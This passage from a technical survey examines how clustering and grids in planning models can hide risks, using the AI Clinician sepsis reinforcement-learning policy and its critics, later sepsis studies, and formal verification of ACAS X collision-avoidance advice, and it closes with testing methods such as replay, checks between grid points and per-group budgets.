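4. It counts how often each treatment led from one cluster to another, and ignores transitions that occurred fewer than five times.
5. It solves the resulting MDP with a reward of 100 for survival, a penalty of 100 for death and a discount factor of 0.99.

The records came from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one Boston hospital. The team used 80% of the admissions to build 500 models with different clusterings, and the other 20% to choose the model with the highest conservative estimate of value. They then tested that model on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals.

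On the test data, the AI Clinician's policy had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' actual treatment. The policy would have given less fluid on average than the doctors did, and would have given vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

This claimed improvement is very large. Without discounting, a value of 84.5 would mean that about 8% of patients die, and discounting makes the implied figure even lower. Hospital mortality in the test data was 16.4%.

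### Faults that come from the clusters

Even if each of the 48 variables had only two values, there would be 281 trillion combinations, so 750 clusters inevitably merge different patients. K-means groups patients with similar measurements, without regard to how they respond to treatment. More clusters would separate more of these patients but leave less data in each cluster. The training records contain roughly 197,000 steps, an average of about 260 per cluster and ten for each combination of cluster and treatment.

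*Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) also criticises grouping time into 4-hour steps. Vasopressors act almost at once, so a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover within one step. Suppose the pressure is 75 for three hours and 45 for one. The average is 67.5, above the usual target of 65. The record then appears to show a doctor giving vasopressors to a patient with normal blood pressure, and the planner may learn to do the same.

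The clusters also discard trends. A patient whose pressure has just fallen to 70 and one whose pressure has just risen to 70 can share a cluster, although the first may need treatment much sooner. Jeter and colleagues add that rapid deterioration is rare in the records, so it has little influence on the transition probabilities.

The rule that ignores rare transitions could make this worse. Suppose doctors gave a treatment 100 times to patients in one cluster, and four of those patients died at the next step. If the rule applies separately to each next state, as the paper's definition of a transition implies, the model drops the four deaths and predicts that the treatment never leads directly to death.

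Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the rule was a safety measure because it limits the planner to treatments that doctors use fairly often. Doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 clusters, and 5% of the time or less in the other 237. In a cluster of average size, 5% is about 13 recorded steps, so one death changes the estimated risk by almost eight percentage points.

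They also conceded that four hours is "quite coarse" and called it a compromise between the available data and the ability to model sudden changes.

### Faults that come from the evaluation

Nobody could test the policy on patients, so the 2018 paper estimated its value from the outcomes of patients whom doctors had treated. The method, weighted importance sampling, gives each patient $i$ a weight

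$$w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

and takes the weighted average of the outcomes. The weight is high if the new policy would probably have given the same treatments. Suppose each agreement multiplies the weight by 3 and each disagreement by 0.1. A patient with one disagreement then counts for a thirtieth as much as a patient with none, and a patient with two counts for a nine-hundredth. A few patients can determine the whole estimate.

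The patients who dominate the AI Clinician's score may also be unusually healthy. In most of the 500 models, a policy of never giving either drug scored higher than the doctors did. Jeter and colleagues took this as a sign that something was wrong with the model or the evaluation. Komorowski and colleagues explained that the estimate for this policy uses only patients who received neither drug, who tend to be the least ill. They argued that the AI Clinician's score doesn't have the same bias because its policy gives more vasopressors than doctors do. This shows that the planner didn't simply learn to withhold treatment, but the patients who dominate its score could still have been less ill than the rest. Comparing the patients' severity on admission would test this.

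Jeter and colleagues also built their own version, using 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs. It recommended no treatment for one patient during long periods of low blood pressure. The clusters' 4-hour steps can't explain this, because the new version used 1-hour steps. Komorowski and colleagues objected that one patient's result from a different model proves little about theirs. The two groups also disagreed about the reward, which counts only survival. Jeter and colleagues wanted the planner to learn the value of normal blood pressure too, while Komorowski and colleagues cited trials in which improving such short-term measures worsened survival.

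To answer doubts about the transition probabilities, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. The model predicted 22.47% mortality, and actual mortality was 22.5%. However, a model that gave every patient a 22.5% risk of death would match equally well. The simulation also followed the doctors' treatments, so it provides little evidence about treatments that the AI Clinician recommends but doctors rarely gave.

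The reply stresses that the system was a proof of concept and nowhere near ready to direct treatment.

### Other ways to describe a patient, 2025 to 2026

Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, isolated the effect of the time step by training policies on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays with steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. They used a neural network to summarise all of a patient's earlier measurements and treatments in 128 numbers, instead of grouping states into clusters. The table gives results for the more stable of their two training methods. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients that would give an equally reliable estimate.

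| Policy's time step | Error in predicting the next measurements | Estimated survival, 1-hour test data | Effective sample size, 1-hour test data | Estimated survival, 4-hour test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.229 | 95.8% | 48 | 94.9% |
| 2 hours | 0.268 | 96.3% | 47 | 94.9% |
| 4 hours | 0.401 | 97.6% | 26 | 94.9% |
| 8 hours | 0.436 | 93.3% | 50 | 94.4% |

Actual survival was 94.1%. Sun and Tang conclude that steps of 1 or 2 hours gave the best and most stable policies overall. The 4-hour policy has the highest single estimate, but its effective sample is only 26 out of about 2,760 test patients. On 4-hour test data, the first three policies are almost indistinguishable, so testing with coarse steps may not reveal what a policy loses by using them.

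The evidence for shorter steps is at most suggestive. The confidence interval for the 2-hour policy on 1-hour data is 94.1% to 98.0%, which barely excludes the doctors' result. Part of the rise in prediction error is unavoidable, since it is harder to predict eight hours ahead than one.

Khakharova, Sakizloglou and Lambers (2025), in *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, changed the description of the patient by representing each record as a graph that changes over time. They found the approach promising, but learning a good description was difficult. *Prediction-guided clustering for sepsis phenotyping* found that the estimated value of a combination of fluid and vasopressor doses differs between groups of patients. Some groups had a wide range of apparently effective doses and others a narrow one. A planner that merged a group of each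 kind could recommend a dose that suits only one of them.

*A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models sepsis as a family of related processes that differ between patients. It also notes that SOFA, a standard score of organ failure, depends partly on the vasopressor dose, so it reflects the treatment as well as the patient's condition. A planner rewarded for lowering the score could do so by stopping the drug, even if the patient got no better.

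In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) examined a policy for a public benchmark that was also built by clustering about 17,000 sepsis records. COOL-MC calculates exact probabilities of events such as survival under a policy. It can also remove inputs one at a time to measure how much the policy relies on each. The policy reached the highest survival probability possible in the model, but it relied mainly on earlier doses and much less on the patient's changing condition. Gross suggests that the policy may have learned to continue existing treatment patterns, which could fail for new patients.

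Survival probability alone would not have shown this. However, the calculation uses the clustered model, so its exact probabilities apply to clusters, and it can't show when two patients should not have been in the same cluster.

### How ACAS X chooses its advice

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to replace TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on large passenger aircraft. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) describes ACAS X as giving only vertical advice, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". Its main purpose is to prevent near-collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

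The designers modelled an encounter as an MDP with a large penalty for a near-collision and a small one for an alert. They solved the MDP in advance on a grid and stored a score for each piece of advice at each grid point. In flight, the system interpolates between the scores at the surrounding points and normally gives the advice with the highest result. This is a form of soft aggregation, since each situation belongs partly to several grid points.

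Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, list the grid values for the version called run 13.

| Quantity | Number of values | Spacing |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in height | 45 | 50 feet near zero, up to 4,000 at the extremes |
| Vertical speed of each aircraft | 25 each | About 4 to 8 feet per second, wider at the extremes |
| Horizontal distance | 101 | 50 feet up to 1,000, then 500 up to 40,000 |
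| Relative horizontal speed | 187 | 10 feet per second, then 50 at high speeds |
| Direction of relative motion | 37 | 5 degrees |
| Previous advice and the pilot's response | 33 | – |

The combined grid has 648,591,384,375 points. They are closest together where a small difference matters most, whereas Feyzabadi and Carpin divided their factory floor into equal rectangles.

### Checking every grid point

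Jeannin and colleagues derived a formula for each type of advice that describes the positions and speeds from which following it prevents a near-collision. They proved the formulas correct with a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a proof. A computer could then test each of the 649 billion grid points with simple arithmetic, without the impossible task of simulating every possible future from all of them.

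The proof assumes that neither aircraft turns, the other aircraft keeps a constant vertical speed, and the system knows all positions and speeds exactly. A grid point is a counterexample if the recommended advice fails the test but some other advice passes.

In 2015, the check found about 15.2 billion counterexamples (2.3% of all points) if the pilot reacts after three seconds and 15.6 billion (2.4%) if the pilot reacts at once. The remaining 98% include points where no advice passes the test, so not all of them were safe.

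Many of the counterexamples were harmless because ACAS X can correct its advice later. The 2016 paper therefore added a second check, which accepts advice that the system can still follow with a safe correction. It repeated both checks for 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration, which took ten 48-core computers about eight days.

| Requirement for the advice | Counterexamples | Points where no advice passes |
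|---|---|---|
| Safe even if the pilot follows it forever | 14.8–15.5 billion | 10.4–13.5 billion |
| Safe if the system can correct it later | 32–899 million | 11.0–14.2 billion |

The first check covered only the roughly 196 billion points where no advice was already in force, and about 8% of those were counterexamples. The second check covered the whole grid. At most 0.14% of the points were counterexamples, and at about another 2% no advice passed. These percentages are not the share of real encounters that would end badly, because they count common and very rare situations equally.

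Some of the remaining cases are serious. In one, both aircraft are descending, the other is 300 feet above and descending faster, and ACAS X recommends continuing the descent. If the pilot takes five seconds to respond and any correction takes effect two seconds later, even the steepest available descent can't prevent a near-collision. An initial instruction not to descend, followed by a suitable correction, would prevent it.

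### What the errors had to do with the grid

Jeannin and colleagues traced one counterexample to its cause. Two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and approaching head-on at 180 feet per second. The aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and the other is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. If both continued, the climbing aircraft would pass about 1,000 feet above the other some 22 seconds later. Instead, ACAS X issues an advisory not to climb. The climbing aircraft levels off after gaining about 155 feet, and the two pass within 67 feet of each other vertically.

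A major cause of the counterexamples was the precomputed table's inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet horizontally. Jeannin and colleagues do not say whether the grid spacing caused this error or how many counterexamples were due to the grid. Some of the other counterexamples occurred because the designers deliberately delay some alerts to avoid disturbing pilots.

The developers began improving the timing estimates in response. They had also found the same kind of "do not climb" error through simulation and were correcting it in a later version. Jeannin and colleagues tested the full system on encounters based on many counterexamples, and it resolved many of these encounters with later advice. They also discussed using the formulas in ACAS X itself, for example to replace advice that fails the test with advice that passes. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses these formulas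 as a test case for reusing safety proofs.

Compressing the table creates a new source of error. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) describes earlier work that trained a neural network to approximate the table to save storage. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) checked networks that give this type of vertical advice and found unsafe recommendations. In one case, the pilot was under instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, and the network's advice was to descend at that rate instead. A check of the original table would not have found these errors, because they are in the networks.

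### Rare dangers lost in an average

The model in the sepsis example would miss the four deaths because it leaves out rare transitions. The warehouse planner would miss the dangerous cell because it averages that cell's risk with the risk of 99 safe cells. A planner can find such errors by replaying the finished plan in the detailed model and comparing the actual cost with the predicted cost. Feyzabadi checked the clustered CMDP plans for the factory floors this way and found the two that had more than double the risk of the exact plans.

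Random replays can still miss a rare danger. If it occurs once in 1,000 runs, it takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Where possible, the test should start from the most dangerous ground states in each cluster, or from every ground state, as the ACAS X check did with its grid points. An interval model does something similar during planning by storing the extremes of each cluster.

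Hospitals have no detailed model of a patient in which to replay a treatment plan, but they can list the transitions that the planner left out and recalculate the death rates with those transitions included. They can also compare predicted and actual deaths in each cluster on records that the planner has not used.

### Danger between grid points

A planner may give safe advice at every grid point and unsafe advice between them. Suppose "climb" scores 10 at one point and 0 at the next, "descend" scores 0 and 10, and "level off" scores 6 at both. Halfway between the points, "climb" and "descend" each score 5, so the system recommends levelling off, although this isn't the best advice at either point. Jeannin and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional grid cell. Neither of their exhaustive checks covered the values between points.

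A test should therefore include situations inside the cells and on both sides of each border. Such a test would also have exposed the maze plans that sent a robot towards rectangles it couldn't reach from its side of a wall. To check a whole cell, Jeannin and colleagues proposed identifying all the advice the system could give somewhere in the cell, then checking whether any of that advice is unsafe somewhere in the cell. If so, the cell needs to be examined more closely, for example by dividing it into smaller cells.

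For the AI Clinician, the borders between groups depend on the clustering. Its developers built 500 clusterings, so one could give the same patient to the model built from each and count how often the recommended dose changes. Frequent changes would mean the advice depends on where the borders lie.

### History that the clusters leave out

Jeter and colleagues' point about falling and rising blood pressure is an example of lost history. The 2018 paper tested one consequence of this loss. If history doesn't matter, a patient's chance of leaving a cluster should not depend on how long the patient has been in it. The records fitted this pattern well for almost all clusters. But the test covers only how long patients stay, and two patients who stay equally long can have very different prospects afterwards.

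A stronger check is to split each cluster by what happened before, such as whether blood pressure was rising or falling, and compare what happens next under the same treatment. If the results differ, the state should include the trend. But there may be too little data for this. A cluster with 260 recorded steps would have about 130 in each half, or about five on average for each of the 25 treatments.

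ACAS X keeps some history by storing the previous advice and whether the pilot seems to be following it. This makes the table 33 times larger, but it lets the system account for a pilot having already begun to climb.

### Harm to a few behind a good average

An average can improve while one group does much worse. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 patients.

| Group | Patients | Deaths with current treatment | Deaths with new plan |
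|---|---|---|---|
| Less ill | 900 | 90 | 63 |
| Severely ill | 100 | 60 | 75 |
| All | 1,000 | 150 | 138 |

The new plan would meet a budget of 140 expected deaths, even though a quarter more of the severely ill patients die. The AI Clinician's value of 84.5 is an average over all patients, so we can't use it to rule out such a pattern. Severity varies widely in practice. In Jeter and colleagues' group, where every patient had needed both drugs, 40% died, compared with 18.9% within 90 days among all the patients in the 2018 Boston data.

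This problem comes from the budget, so it can remain even if every cluster is accurate. Replaying the plan would reveal it only if the test reported results for each group and for the worst individual runs as well as the overall average. A planner can then give each vulnerable group its own budget. In the example, a separate limit of 60 deaths among the severely ill would rule out the new plan.
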